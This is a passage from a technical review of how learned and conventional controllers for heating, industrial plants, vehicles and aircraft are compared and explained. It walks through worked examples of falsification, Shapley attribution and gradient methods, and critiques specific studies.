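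Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network's average power over the winter is 1.2 kW and that a feature attribution divides the extra 0.8 kW among all four inputs: +0.4 for the outdoor temperature, +0.3 for the price, +0.2 for the time of day and −0.1 for the room temperature. The operator would conclude that the heater is running mainly because it is cold outside. This is true in the sense that the network would use less power in milder weather. But the cold accounts for only 1.6 kW, the amount needed to hold the room at 21 °C, and the operator wanted to know about the other 0.4 kW. He would also expect the heater to keep running after seven, when it is just as cold, but the network switches it off then.

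An explanation by consequences would compare the network's plan with an alternative, such as holding the room at 21 °C. Ignoring the discount factor and the quarter-hour steps, the room model gives these results:

| | Heat at 2 kW until seven | Hold 21 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from 5:00 to 7:00 | 40 cents | 32 cents |
| Room temperature at 7:00 | 22.3 °C | 21 °C |
| Electricity from 7:00 to 7:24 | 0 cents | 25 cents |
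| Room temperature at 7:24 | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Total cost | 40 cents | 57 cents |

In words, the explanation is, "Heating now costs 8 cents more before seven and saves 25 cents afterwards, and the room never falls below 21 °C." From this, the operator can predict that the heater will switch off at seven. He can also check the explanation against the electricity meter and the thermometer, which he could not do with the attribution.

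The expected return of an action does not show when the rewards arrive, even if reward decomposition splits it into electricity and discomfort. Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train the agent to predict each of its next N rewards separately. For the early heating, the agent would predict eight quarter-hours at −5 cents and then one at 0, while for holding the target it would predict eight at −4 and then one at −16, which shows the price rise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends this idea to other outcomes, which could include the room's temperature at each step. Its method can also estimate the outcomes of actions that the policy would not choose, so that a user can compare them. Such methods are still uncommon. Saulières found 31 works that explain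 single actions by their expected outcomes, and only five of them describe a sequence of future steps.

An explanation by consequences depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. If the network had held 21 °C until six and then heated at 3 kW, the room would have reached 23.5 °C by seven and the heater could have stayed off for 44 minutes. This would have saved about 33 cents compared with holding the target, almost twice as much as the network saved. Comparing the network's plan only with holding the target therefore makes a mediocre decision look good. Krajna and colleagues point out that explanations which answer "why not?" are only as useful as the user's question. The predictions may also be wrong. If electricity stays cheap all day on a public holiday, the network will still predict a saving, although there will be none.

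The best objection to delay as a cause of the lag is that designers can give a controller information about future conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (2022) gives its controller electricity prices and outdoor temperatures for the next eight hours, so an attribution method could link an action directly to the price at seven o'clock, for example. A readable controller can also act hours ahead. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024) uses a three-line cooling rule as a baseline for a house where electricity costs ten times as much between noon and six. The rule sets the thermostat to 30 °C when electricity is expensive. When electricity is cheap but will be expensive later, it sets the thermostat to 15 °C to cool the house before the price rises. Otherwise, it sets the thermostat to 20 °C.

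Delay also matters more in some plants than in others. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) grades four simulated cooling tasks by how strongly one hour's decision affects later ones. It rates the link as strong for a plant with a 400 m³ storage tank but weak for a condenser-water system and a chilled-water system, so delay cannot account for a shortage of explanations for those two systems.

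### Feedback and physics

Unlike a classifier, a controller influences its next input, because its action changes the state of the system. If the operator asks why the heater is off at ten past seven, the immediate reason is that the room is warm, but the room is warm because of what the network did at five. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the same dependence in training, where each action influences future states and the data the agent observes.

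This dependence causes trouble for methods that explain an action by altering its inputs. To test how much the room temperature matters, such a method might set it to 15 °C and observe the network's action. But the network has kept the room above 20 °C all winter, so its action at 15 °C may be mostly an accident of training. An attribution based on such states partly describes behaviour that never occurs in closed loop.

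Some of the difficulties that Krajna and colleagues list, such as working out which action earned a reward and learning from dependent data, affect training more directly than explanation. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed function, like a classifier, and an engineer can alter its inputs however she likes. She can also run the controller in a simulator, record the states it reaches and restrict the altered inputs to those states. Explanation is still possible when there is feedback, but it takes more work because it requires a simulator.

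Continuous signals create a different problem. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) criticises an earlier method of tracing the causes of failures for treating every variable as binary. In the heated room, such a method would record the heater as "on" at both 1.6 kW and 2 kW, so the explanation would omit the 0.4 kW difference. LIME and Shapley values accept continuous inputs, but in their simplest forms they alter each input independently of the others. If the network also received the previous temperature reading, they might combine a reading of 21 °C with one of 15 °C a quarter of an hour later, although the room cannot cool by more than 0.8 degrees in that time, even with the heater off.

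Physics can also make explanation easier. The network for the room has four inputs, each with a unit and a meaning, whereas a photograph has many thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. An engineer can check an explanation by consequences against the energy balance, and would know it was wrong if it predicted that an extra 0.4 kW would warm the room by five degrees in two hours.

Researchers have begun to develop explanation methods specifically for control. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) uses inverse optimal control, which looks for a cost function that would make the controller's behaviour optimal. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) finds that many existing methods work on only one kind of system and require knowledge of both control and explainable AI. Its framework treats the controller as a black box in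 a feedback loop, but is tested only on an inverted pendulum and a small robot avoiding obstacles. The shortage of people trained in both fields may slow the research as much as the physics of the systems does.

### Access to plants and operators

A researcher can test an explanation of a fault detector on recorded data. An explanation of a controller often concerns what would have happened under a different action, which the recorded data don't show. To test it, the researcher needs to try other actions on the real system or on a good simulator of it. A building owner may well share a year of temperature readings but refuse to allow experiments with the heating in January.

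Even basic data can be missing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* reported in 2022 that its authors knew of no public data on time-varying electricity prices for European households. They used wholesale prices instead, which leave out taxes and grid charges. Simulators now seem less of an obstacle for buildings. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* trained its controllers in an existing simulated house, and *V-SHiNE* (2026) offers a virtual smart home built for evaluating explanations. But a simulator cannot replace a plant operator who has to decide whether to override the controller.

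A shortage of experts makes it harder to organise studies in which they assess explanations, but it does not explain why a field would do without such studies. The shortage affects explainable AI as a whole. Suh and colleagues found several studies that tested only two or three experts and many that used students in place of the intended users. Doctors also have little time, yet 104 of the 371 cancer-imaging publications had experts or users assess the explanations.

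### What control engineers already know

Counts of explainable AI papers leave out the methods control engineers have long used to understand feedback loops. One is the step response, which shows what the plant does after a sudden change. If someone raises the target of the heated room by one degree while the PI law is in control, the room reaches the new target after about 86 minutes, overshoots it by 0.08 degrees an hour or so later, and then settles. The law and the room model are both linear, so as long as the heater stays within its limits, the response to a two-degree change is exactly twice as large, and one short test shows how the room responds to a whole range of changes.

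A gain margin is the factor by which the controller's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The textbook process described earlier becomes unstable at a gain of 8, so its margin at a gain of 5 is 1.6. An engineer who knows the margin knows how far the plant can differ from her model before the controller becomes dangerous. She could not learn this from a list of important inputs.

The lag would look smaller if all related work from other fields counted towards explanation. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists one study that explains failures with a debugger. In another, researchers move the obstacles in scenes that led to a failure, which shows which parts of the surroundings are associated with the failure but does not explain it. Saulières recommends statistical model checking, which runs a system many times and estimates how reliably it satisfies a condition.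 For the room, the condition could be that the temperature never stays below 19 °C for more than an hour.

These tools are less useful for neural networks. An engineer can test the network's response to a sudden drop in outdoor temperature, but the network is not linear, so a drop twice as large may not have twice the effect. She can also multiply its output by a growing factor until the loop becomes unstable, but the margin she finds holds only near the conditions she tested, and the question at five in the morning was not about stability.

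A simple experiment in the same tradition can partly answer that question. In a simulator, the engineer moves the price rise from seven o'clock to nine and changes nothing else. The network still starts heating at five, because it receives only the current price and the time, and at five both are the same as before. It has learned to heat at a certain hour, and will keep doing so if the electricity company changes the tariff.

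## Conventional and learned controllers compared on performance alone

An engineer can test any controller by moving the price rise in a simulator and watching the plant, because this changes only the inputs. Researchers have used tests of this kind to compare conventional and learned controllers. They measured how accurately, cheaply and safely each controller ran the plant, but not how well a person could understand the controller.

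### Nine plants, each with two kinds of controller

In 2022 few public models of industrial plant with learned controllers existed, partly because companies keep such models confidential. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) collected nine open models built in Simulink, a widely used engineering modelling program. Each came with a conventional controller. Adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a chemical reactor and a landing rocket used model predictive control. A steam condenser and a water tank used PID control, a wind turbine used PID control with a lookup table, and an engine's fuel system used PI control with a second controller that estimates the air flow.

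Song and colleagues then trained neural networks to replace these controllers and left the plants unchanged. In the steam condenser, for example, both the PID law and the network set the flow of cooling water to hold the pressure at a target while the flow of steam varies. The learned controllers had an advantage in this comparison because the team tried several training algorithms, network settings and reward functions for each plant and kept the best results, but used the conventional controllers that came with the models.

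They took the requirements from each model's documentation and sorted them into five kinds. For cruise control, where a car follows another for 50 seconds, these are:

| Requirement | Cruise control example | Score over 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | The gap never falls below the safe distance | Share of simulations that comply |
| Soft safety | The car stays at or below its set speed | Average and largest deviation |
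| Steady state | The gap settles slightly above the safe distance | Share of time in that state |
| Resilience | If the gap shrinks below that level, it recovers within a second | Share of recoveries |
| Liveness | The car moves at some point | Share of simulations that comply |

The last requirement catches a controller that stays safe by doing nothing, like a heater that never switches on.

In a first test with 100 random input signals per plant, the conventional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones on hard safety in seven of the nine plants. The exceptions were the condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers overshot their targets. The learned controllers reached a steady state well in all nine plants but did worse than the conventional ones on parking and the wind turbine. Song and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to balance several requirements or control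 outputs with a single reward. However, every plant had at least one controller that never broke the hard safety requirement, so random inputs were too mild to distinguish the controllers.

### How falsification finds a violation

Falsification searches for an input that makes the system violate a requirement. It needs a score, called the robustness value, for how close each simulation came to a violation. The value is positive if the system met the requirement with some margin and negative if the system violated it. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on signals over time, and the formula determines how to compute the value. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out the rules in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*. If a signal must stay above 3 and is now at 5, the value is 2.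 If two conditions must both hold, the value is the smaller of their two values. Similarly, "always" takes the lowest value over a period and "eventually" takes the highest.

Take the requirement that the heated room must, at any time during an hour, come within one degree of its target in the next ten minutes. With T for the room temperature and r for the target, the robustness value is

ρ = min over t from 0 to 60 of [ max over t′ from t to t + 10 of ( 1 − |T(t′) − r| ) ]

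The expression in parentheses is the margin at one moment. The maximum gives the best margin within ten minutes, and the minimum gives the result for the worst starting time.

Suppose the room has settled at a night setting of 20 °C, it is 5 °C outside, and someone raises the target to 21.6 °C. The controller responds with the full 3 kW. The room model gives this trace:

| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
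|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 20.00 | 20.25 | 20.49 | 20.73 | 20.97 |
| Distance from target | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Margin | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The best margin within ten minutes is −0.11 degrees starting from minute 0, 0.13 from minute 5 and 0.37 from minute 10, and it keeps rising as the room approaches the target. The lowest margin is the first, so the trace violates the requirement by 0.11 degrees.

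A search program would have to find the violation at 21.6 °C by trial. It might first simulate the hour with a target of 21 °C and get a robustness value of 0.49, then try 21.4 °C and get 0.09. Since the value fell as the target rose, the program tries a higher target, gets −0.11 at 21.6 °C and stops. If it found no negative value within its simulation limit, it would report no violation, but one could still exist. The program uses only the input and the resulting trace, so it can test a PID law and a neural network in the same way.

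An engineer cannot tell from the violation alone what is at fault. In this trace the heater was already at full power, so no controller could have met the requirement, and the engineer would have to fit a larger heater or relax the requirement. A controller that used only 2 kW would fail even at 21.3 °C, with a value of −0.14, whereas full power passes there with 0.19. The controller is at fault in that case, but the engineer learns this only by comparing the two runs.

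Zhang and colleagues search for small changes in the plant that cause a violation. In one example, a learned controller keeps a simulated car between two boundaries under the settings used in training, but the car crosses one when the effects of its steering and speed commands change. The search tries different changes and, for each, looks for a run that breaks the requirement. It prioritizes small changes because they are more likely to occur in practice. For the heated room with a target of 21.4 °C, a heater that delivered 10% less power than expected would be enough to cause a violation.

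### What the search found in 2022

Song and colleagues used four search algorithms to look for violations of the hard safety requirement, running each for 30 trials per controller with up to 300 simulations per trial. For six of the plants, the table shows the largest number of trials in which any one algorithm found a violation. The abbreviations in the last column stand for training algorithms, such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

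| Plant | Conventional controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Predictive: 16 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
| Lane keeping | Predictive: 30 | DDPG 0, A2C 30, PPO 30, SAC 30 |
| Parking | Predictive: 0 | DDPG 30, TD3 30 |
| Chemical reactor | Predictive: 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Fuel system | PI with air-flow estimate: 11 | DDPG 0, A2C 30, PPO 30 |
| Steam condenser | PID: 30 | A2C 0, DDPG 0, PPO 0 |

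Neither conventional nor learned controllers were consistently safer. For lane keeping, cruise control and the fuel system, the choice of training algorithm made as much difference as the choice between a conventional and a learned controller. A study that tested only one learned controller on the fuel system could have found either type safer, depending on which learned controller it tested.

Some of the conventional controllers were also weak baselines. The condenser's PID controller violated its requirement in the first simulation of every trial, so almost any steam flow would have caused a violation. That may reflect its tuning more than the limits of PID control. The results for the wind turbine conflicted. The learned controllers did worse than the conventional one in the random test, but one algorithm found violations by the conventional controller in all 30 trials and none by the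 two learned ones.

Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods fall short for learned controllers, but their results support a narrower claim, that some algorithms miss violations that others find. When a search finds no violation, it may have failed or the controller may be safe. The search has clearly failed only if another algorithm finds a violation by the same controller. This happened with the fuel system's learned PPO controller, for which one algorithm found violations in all 30 trials and two others found none. It also happened with the fuel system's conventional controller, so the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

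They also combined the two kinds of controller in four of the plants. One version averaged the two outputs, another switched between the controllers at random, and a third switched according to the state of the plant, for example by handing control to whichever recovered faster when the error grew large. They recommend the third version, which did best on most of their measures. An engineer can read its switching rule to see which controller is acting, but the rule does not explain what the network does when it is in control. Switching this way can also bring back the weaknesses of the conventional controller. In the chemical reactor, the search found violations by the switching controller in up to 11 of 30 trials but none by the learned controllers alone.

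### Later tests on the same plants

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) reused eight of the nine plants, leaving out the water tank. Its results for the steam condenser differ sharply from the earlier ones. One of the same search programs found violations in 24 to 29 of 30 runs for each of four learned controllers, and in all 30 for the PID controller. Song and colleagues had found no violations for any of their three learned controllers.

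The requirement probably explains much of the difference. Song and colleagues allowed the pressure to deviate by 0.5 in either direction, while Yusuf and Gaaloul required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. A controller's safety record therefore means little without the exact formula used to test it.

The search took 0.2 seconds on average to find a violation by the PID controller and 73.9 seconds to find one by the learned controllers. Across the condenser, wind turbine and fuel system, Yusuf and Gaaloul report in their text that it found violations of seven of the eight requirements for the conventional controllers and five for the learned ones, but a table gives the counts as eight and six. They take the results as evidence that learned controllers are harder to verify. The results are equally consistent with the learned controllers violating their requirements less often,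 which would also make violations take longer to find.

Yusuf and Gaaloul also compared the structure of the two versions of each plant's model. The versions with learned controllers had more blocks in their Simulink diagrams for six of the eight plants, and averaged 349 blocks against 289 for the conventional versions. Block counts are a poor measure of readability, even though engineers read Simulink models block by block, because they leave out the neural network's weights. The lane-keeping model has 604 blocks with predictive control and 210 with a learned controller, but the lower count doesn't make the learned controller easier to understand.

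### Steering an underwater vehicle

A fairer test gives the conventional controllers some tuning too. In *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, Sarhadi (2025) compared six controllers that use the rudder of a simulated underwater vehicle to turn it to a given heading. Two used model predictive control, one was a neural network trained with DDPG, and three were what he calls PID controllers, although by his description they have no integral term and are therefore PD controllers.

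He used eleven criteria. Six concern tracking, such as how long the vehicle takes to settle on its heading and how far it overshoots. Three concern rudder use, and two concern robustness, measured by the gain margin and the delay margin. The delay margin is the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The first test was a small turn under ideal conditions. The second was a 20-degree turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, a disturbance, sensor noise and behaviour missing from the design model. It also added a pass-or-fail check for stability.

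In the first test a PD controller was among the two best, but in the second it became unstable. Adding one parameter, an anti-windup gain that takes account of the rudder's limits, made it one of the best again. Had Sarhadi tested only the first version, the learned controller would have beaten it easily. These are some of the results of the second test for three controllers:

| | Predictive control with rudder limits | PD with anti-windup | Learned (DDPG) |
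|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 3.05% | 1.02% | 8.95% |
| Settling time | 3.82 s | 2.77 s | 5.60 s |
| Total rudder use | 97 | 758 | 353 |
| Total rudder movement | 102 | 96,100 | 34,700 |
| Delay margin | 1.95 s | 0.19 s | 0.41 s |

Sarhadi ranks predictive control with rudder limits first and PD with anti-windup second. This ranking is a judgement, as he does not use a formula to combine the criteria. The PD controller held the heading more accurately than the predictive one but moved the rudder more than 900 times as much, which would wear out a real actuator. The learned controller had the largest gain margin in this test but took several days to tune. The study covers only one learned controller and one vehicle, so it doesn't establish how the three approaches rank in general.

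Sarhadi deliberately leaves interpretability out of the criteria. He treats every controller as a black box and reveals which is which only after presenting the results. This is a fair way to compare performance, but it removes the advantage of a controller that an engineer can read. He notes that the PD controller has only three parameters and is easy to retune, and he considers this simplicity a reason for the popularity of PID in industry, but he did not test whether engineers understood the PD controller better.

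*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that uses learning to adjust conventional controllers instead of replacing them. In one version a neural network changes the three gains of a PID law at every step, and in another it changes the weights in the cost function of a predictive controller. An engineer can still read the PID law and see how the current gains produce the action, but not why the network produced those gains.

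Garcés and colleagues tested these controllers and conventional ones on a simulated plant with noise, delays and cyberattacks. They measured tracking error, computational load and resilience, and no controller was best on all three. One resilience measure is 1 minus the ratio of the error after recovery to the error before the attack, so a controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. Researchers therefore need to check a formula before they adopt it as a standard.

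### Interpretability as a row in a table

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review, includes interpretability among its eight criteria for comparing controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The other criteria include data needs, commissioning effort, computing load, safety and ease of retrofitting. The review compares four families of controllers: thermostats and fixed rules, PID and PI control, reinforcement learning, and a mixed group of hybrids.

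Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues based the interpretability row on earlier literature. It contains descriptions but no measurements, such as how well people understood a controller or predicted what it would do. They describe the logic of fixed rules as deterministic. For PID, the gains specify the control law completely, and an engineer can observe their effect on the step response. For reinforcement learning, they list limited interpretability, distrust among users and the need for methods such as LIME. For hybrids, they rate models whose coefficients have a physical meaning as more interpretable than machine-learning models.

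Some of that literature is not about controllers. One entry contrasts a model that identifies distinct thermal states with a neural network that does not, but both models forecast a wall's temperature. The entry for PID is also optimistic, because the gains alone do not explain why the heater in the example room kept running at full power after the window was shut.

The table also puts model predictive control in the same column as PID laws tuned by reinforcement learning and neural networks trained to respect physical laws. A predictive controller with a checked model of the room and a network that has learned from physical equations differ greatly in what an engineer can read, so a single entry for both cannot show which is easier to understand.

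Even the performance figures cannot be used to rank the controllers. The savings the review reports for reinforcement learning range from 5–12% of heating energy in one study to 20–70% of energy cost in another. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues warn that the studies used different baselines and measures, and that some were simulations and others field tests. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by running both kinds of controller on the same plant under the same requirements.

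### What a study of explanations could reuse

The 2022 benchmark already provides much of what a comparison of explanations needs. Its models are public, each plant has a conventional and a learned controller for the same task, and the requirements are formulas that a program can check. Falsification adds specific failures to explain. For example, an engineer could be given the steam flow that drove the condenser out of its pressure band and asked to explain why this happened. Sarhadi's criteria would help to ensure that a controller did not win the comparison by sacrificing performance for readability.

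None of these experiments produced an explanation of a learned controller or tested whether people could predict what a controller would do. Five of the nine conventional controllers in the benchmark are predictive controllers whose individual actions nobody can retrace by hand, so an experimenter cannot count every conventional controller as a white box. Song and colleagues list finding the root causes of violations as a task for future research.

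## A compressed-air plant where only the learned controller is explained

Unlike the study by Song and colleagues, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains a learned controller. It also compares the controller's energy use with that of the one already installed in a factory. But it doesn't explain the installed controller, so readers can't tell which of the two an engineer would understand better.

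### The plant, the simulator and the reward

The factory makes tools and runs on compressed air from three 30 kW compressors. Two have variable speed, and the third is either on or off. The tanks and pipes hold about 5 m³ of air. Bezold and colleagues recorded pressure, air flow and electric power every five seconds for about two weeks, and used these data to set up a simulator. It updates the pressure p at each step by

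p(t + Δt) = p(t) + ΔV · p(t) / V

where V is the storage volume and ΔV is the air supplied minus the air used. A surplus of 0.05 m³ in a 5 m³ store raises the pressure by 1%, for example from 7.90 to 7.98 bar.

The controller's state is the pressure, a forecast of air demand and the current level of each compressor. The forecast covers one, three or five steps. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, the network receives seven numbers. The controller's action is a target level for each compressor. Bezold and colleagues say the controller anticipates demand, but even the longest forecast reaches only 25 seconds ahead.

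The reward is the negative sum of three costs:

R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

The energy cost uses a constant electricity price. The switching penalty applies when the on-off compressor switches more often than its manufacturer allows. The pressure penalty is

α · max(0, p / p_ref − 1)

where p_ref is the reference pressure and α sets the size of the penalty. With a reference of 8 bar, a pressure of 8.2 bar costs 0.025α and a pressure of 5 bar costs nothing. Bezold and colleagues write that this term discourages deviations from the reference, but the formula penalises only excess pressure. Under the reward as printed, the best policy would be to leave every compressor off. The trained controller doesn't do this, so the simulator probably included some further penalty or constraint that the paper omits.

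The listed inputs also omit the count of recent switches. The network may track this count through its long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one step to the next. This complicates the explanations, because the same seven input values could lead to different actions after different histories. Bezold and colleagues nevertheless treat the action as a function of the current state alone, and they do not report how they set the memory when computing the explanations.

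### A saving of 4% on one day

Bezold and colleagues tried two training algorithms and kept the one that learned reliably, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They ran the trained controller in the simulator with demand recorded in the factory. On a day they call representative, it held a lower average pressure than the installed controller, stayed below the 8 bar upper limit and used about 4% less energy. With all three compressors at full power, a 4% saving would be 3.6 kW.

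This is weak evidence that the learned controller is better. It covers one day, and Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days to later work. The learned controller ran only in simulation, while the installed one had run the real plant, so any error in the simulator could distort the difference. They don't report a lower pressure limit or how often the pressure was too low for the tools. The saving comes from avoiding unnecessary pressure, and the study does not test whether an engineer might achieve some of it by lowering the installed controller's target.

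### Probing the policy with constructed states

The first explanation step is policy probing, in which the experimenter constructs states, feeds them to the network and records its actions. Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at one of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The output rose smoothly with demand in a version of the plant with one compressor, but in jumps with three. Bezold and colleagues interpret the jumps as the points where the network brings in another compressor.

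An engineer can read these curves and check them against her knowledge of the plant. But each curve covers only a small part of the policy, since a grid with ten values for each of seven inputs would have ten million states. Four of the five pressures were also at or above the 8 bar limit, and the fifth was 0.1 bar below it, so the curves show little about what the controller would do if a hose burst and the pressure fell sharply.

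### Gradients

The second step measures how much the action changes when one input changes slightly. For input j, Bezold and colleagues averaged the size of this gradient over N = 800 random states:

Gⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ |∂π(sᵢ) / ∂sⱼ|

With one compressor, the network responded almost entirely to pressure. With three, pressure still had the most effect, followed by the demand forecast for the next step. Later forecasts and the compressor levels had less effect. Because the formula uses absolute values, it does not show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

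The scale of the inputs also affects the ranking. In the data that Bezold and colleagues plot, the normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3 and the forecast from 0 to 1, so a one-unit change in pressure exceeds its whole range. Multiplying each gradient by its input's range (about 0.6 for pressure and 1 for the forecast) would compare the effects of the two inputs over their ranges, and would reduce pressure's lead.

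A gradient can also be zero for the input that matters most. Suppose the heated room is 5 degrees below target and a proportional law with a gain of 0.8 kW per degree controls the heater. The law gives 4 kW, but the heater can supply only 3 kW. Warming the room slightly would not change the power, so the gradient is zero, even though the heater is on only because the room is cold. The on-off compressor causes the opposite problem, because a small change in the network's output can have a large effect. The compressor appears to start when the network's output for it passes about 0.5, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 starts a 30 kW machine.

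### Shapley attribution

The third step uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies the Shapley rule to the inputs of a model. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{j} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs without j, and f(S) is the output when the controller is given only the inputs in S. The formula averages the change in output from adding j over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

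Suppose a controller has two inputs, x and y. Its output is 0 with neither input, 2 with x alone, 1 with y alone and 6 with both.

| Order | Change when x joins | Change when y joins |
|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| y, then x | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The shares, 3.5 and 2.5, add up to the output of 6. The two inputs account for only 3 of this separately, and the other 3 appears only when both are present. The rule divides the second 3 equally between the inputs, so an engineer who sees only the shares can't tell that half the output depends on the combination.

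A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces absent inputs with values from a set of background states. The choice of background changes the answer. Let x = 1 mean that the pressure is low and y = 1 that the forecast demand is high, with 0 for ordinary values. The formula 2x + y + 3xy gives the four outputs above. Here is how three baselines explain the same output of 6:

| Baseline state | Output at baseline | Share of low pressure | Share of high demand |
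|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure, ordinary demand | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Low pressure, ordinary demand | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary pressure, high demand | 1 | 5 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, but each is the answer to a different question. If demand is high every morning, an operator who asks why the compressors are working harder than on other mornings needs the last row. Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 randomly sampled background states but don't report how they drew them, so it is unclear how close this reference is to the factory's normal operation.

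Bezold and colleagues computed attributions for 120 further states. Pressure again had the largest average share, usually followed by the demand forecast for the next step. Low pressure raised the output and high pressure lowered it, almost linearly. A high forecast raised it. Nine constructed cases, which combined low, nominal and high pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%, showed the same pattern. They also plotted attributions over time while varying either demand or pressure and holding the other constant. They call these closed-loop trajectories, but in a closed loop the pressure would have responded to the compressors.

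They conclude that the compressor levels play a secondary role. However, they explained the sum of the actions for all compressors, which can hide a large effect. If a high level on one compressor makes the network raise that machine's target by 0.4 and lower another's by 0.4, the input's share of the sum is zero. The explanation would not show that the network is moving load from one machine to another.

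### Inputs that depend on each other

The simplest form of SHAP varies each input independently, so it can test the network on states that the plant rarely or never reaches, such as high demand five seconds from now and none ten seconds from now.

An extreme case is a plant with two pressure sensors, a and b, that always agree. Suppose both readings are 1 and the baseline is 0. Three different networks could then give the same output of 6:

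| Network | Share of sensor a | Share of sensor b |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | 6 | 0 |
| 3a + 3b | 3 | 3 |
| 12a − 6b | 12 | −6 |

The networks control the plant identically while both sensors work, but their explanations differ greatly. The differences are real and would matter if one sensor failed. Another version of the method fills in a missing reading with a value that fits the known one. It would give each sensor a share of 3 in all three networks, even though the first network ignores sensor b. An engineer has to choose between an explanation that relies on impossible states and one that may give a share to an input the network ignores.

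Two studies of flight control at Delft University of Technology show the effect in practice. In the first, van Zijl (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, applied SHAP to a learned controller for a simulated Cessna Citation. One of its inputs was the pitch rate q, the speed at which the nose rises, and another was the error, q minus the target rate q_ref. The attributions implied that these two inputs contributed

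−0.408 · q + 0.746 · (q − q_ref)

to the elevator angle. A positive elevator angle pushes the nose down. The first term therefore looks dangerous, because it raises the nose further when the nose is already rising. van Zijl notes that the error term outweighs it. Collecting the terms in q gives

0.338 · q − 0.746 · q_ref

In this form, the pitch rate has a stabilising effect. The control law is the same, but the sign of the pitch rate's contribution has reversed because the other input is now the target instead of the error. A follow-up study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023), plots the target rate and does find a positive slope for the pitch rate and a negative one for the target. Its aircraft flew under different conditions, so the choice of inputs may not be the only cause of the reversal.

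### Flying the explanation

The Delft controllers continue to learn in flight, but SHAP assumes a fixed network, so van Zijl divided the flight into segments in which the weights hardly changed. Within each segment, each input's attribution varied linearly with its value. The average slopes gave a complete four-coefficient control law for the elevator and similar laws for the ailerons and rudder.

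These linear laws then replaced the neural networks in the simulator for a flight with climbs, descents and turns. The aircraft remained stable and the ailerons moved almost as before, but the pitch rate followed its target less accurately. Van Zijl suggests this is because the fixed law could not adapt during the flight. Using the explanation as a white-box controller showed how much closed-loop performance was lost through the simplification.

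de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen repeated the analysis close to the stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. The attributions again formed nearly straight lines. But when they rebuilt the linear law and applied it to the recorded states, its elevator commands did not match those of the network. The weights had varied by less than 10% in the chosen segment, but this was enough to change the law. With ten shorter segments, the match was much better in one of the two pitch manoeuvres. The tidy plots alone would not have revealed the error.

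Bezold and colleagues could have run a similar check. The attributions for pressure and for the next step's demand were also close to straight lines, so an engineer could write a linear law from them, add thresholds for starting the compressors and run the resulting controller in the simulator. The factory would have a readable controller if this one saved nearly as much as the network. Much smaller savings would mean that the attributions had left out something important.

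### What the compressed-air study did not compare

Bezold and colleagues applied the three steps only to the learned controller. The installed controller's logic is proprietary and can't be published, but explaining it might still be possible. Policy probing and SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so the manufacturer could have run both without disclosing any code. Gradients would be less useful if the installed controller consists of on-off rules, because their output changes only in jumps.

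The study reports no test with operators or engineers, such as asking them to predict what the compressors would do, find a fault or decide whether to override the controller. The researchers call the learned controller "interpretable" because they found the plots physically plausible.

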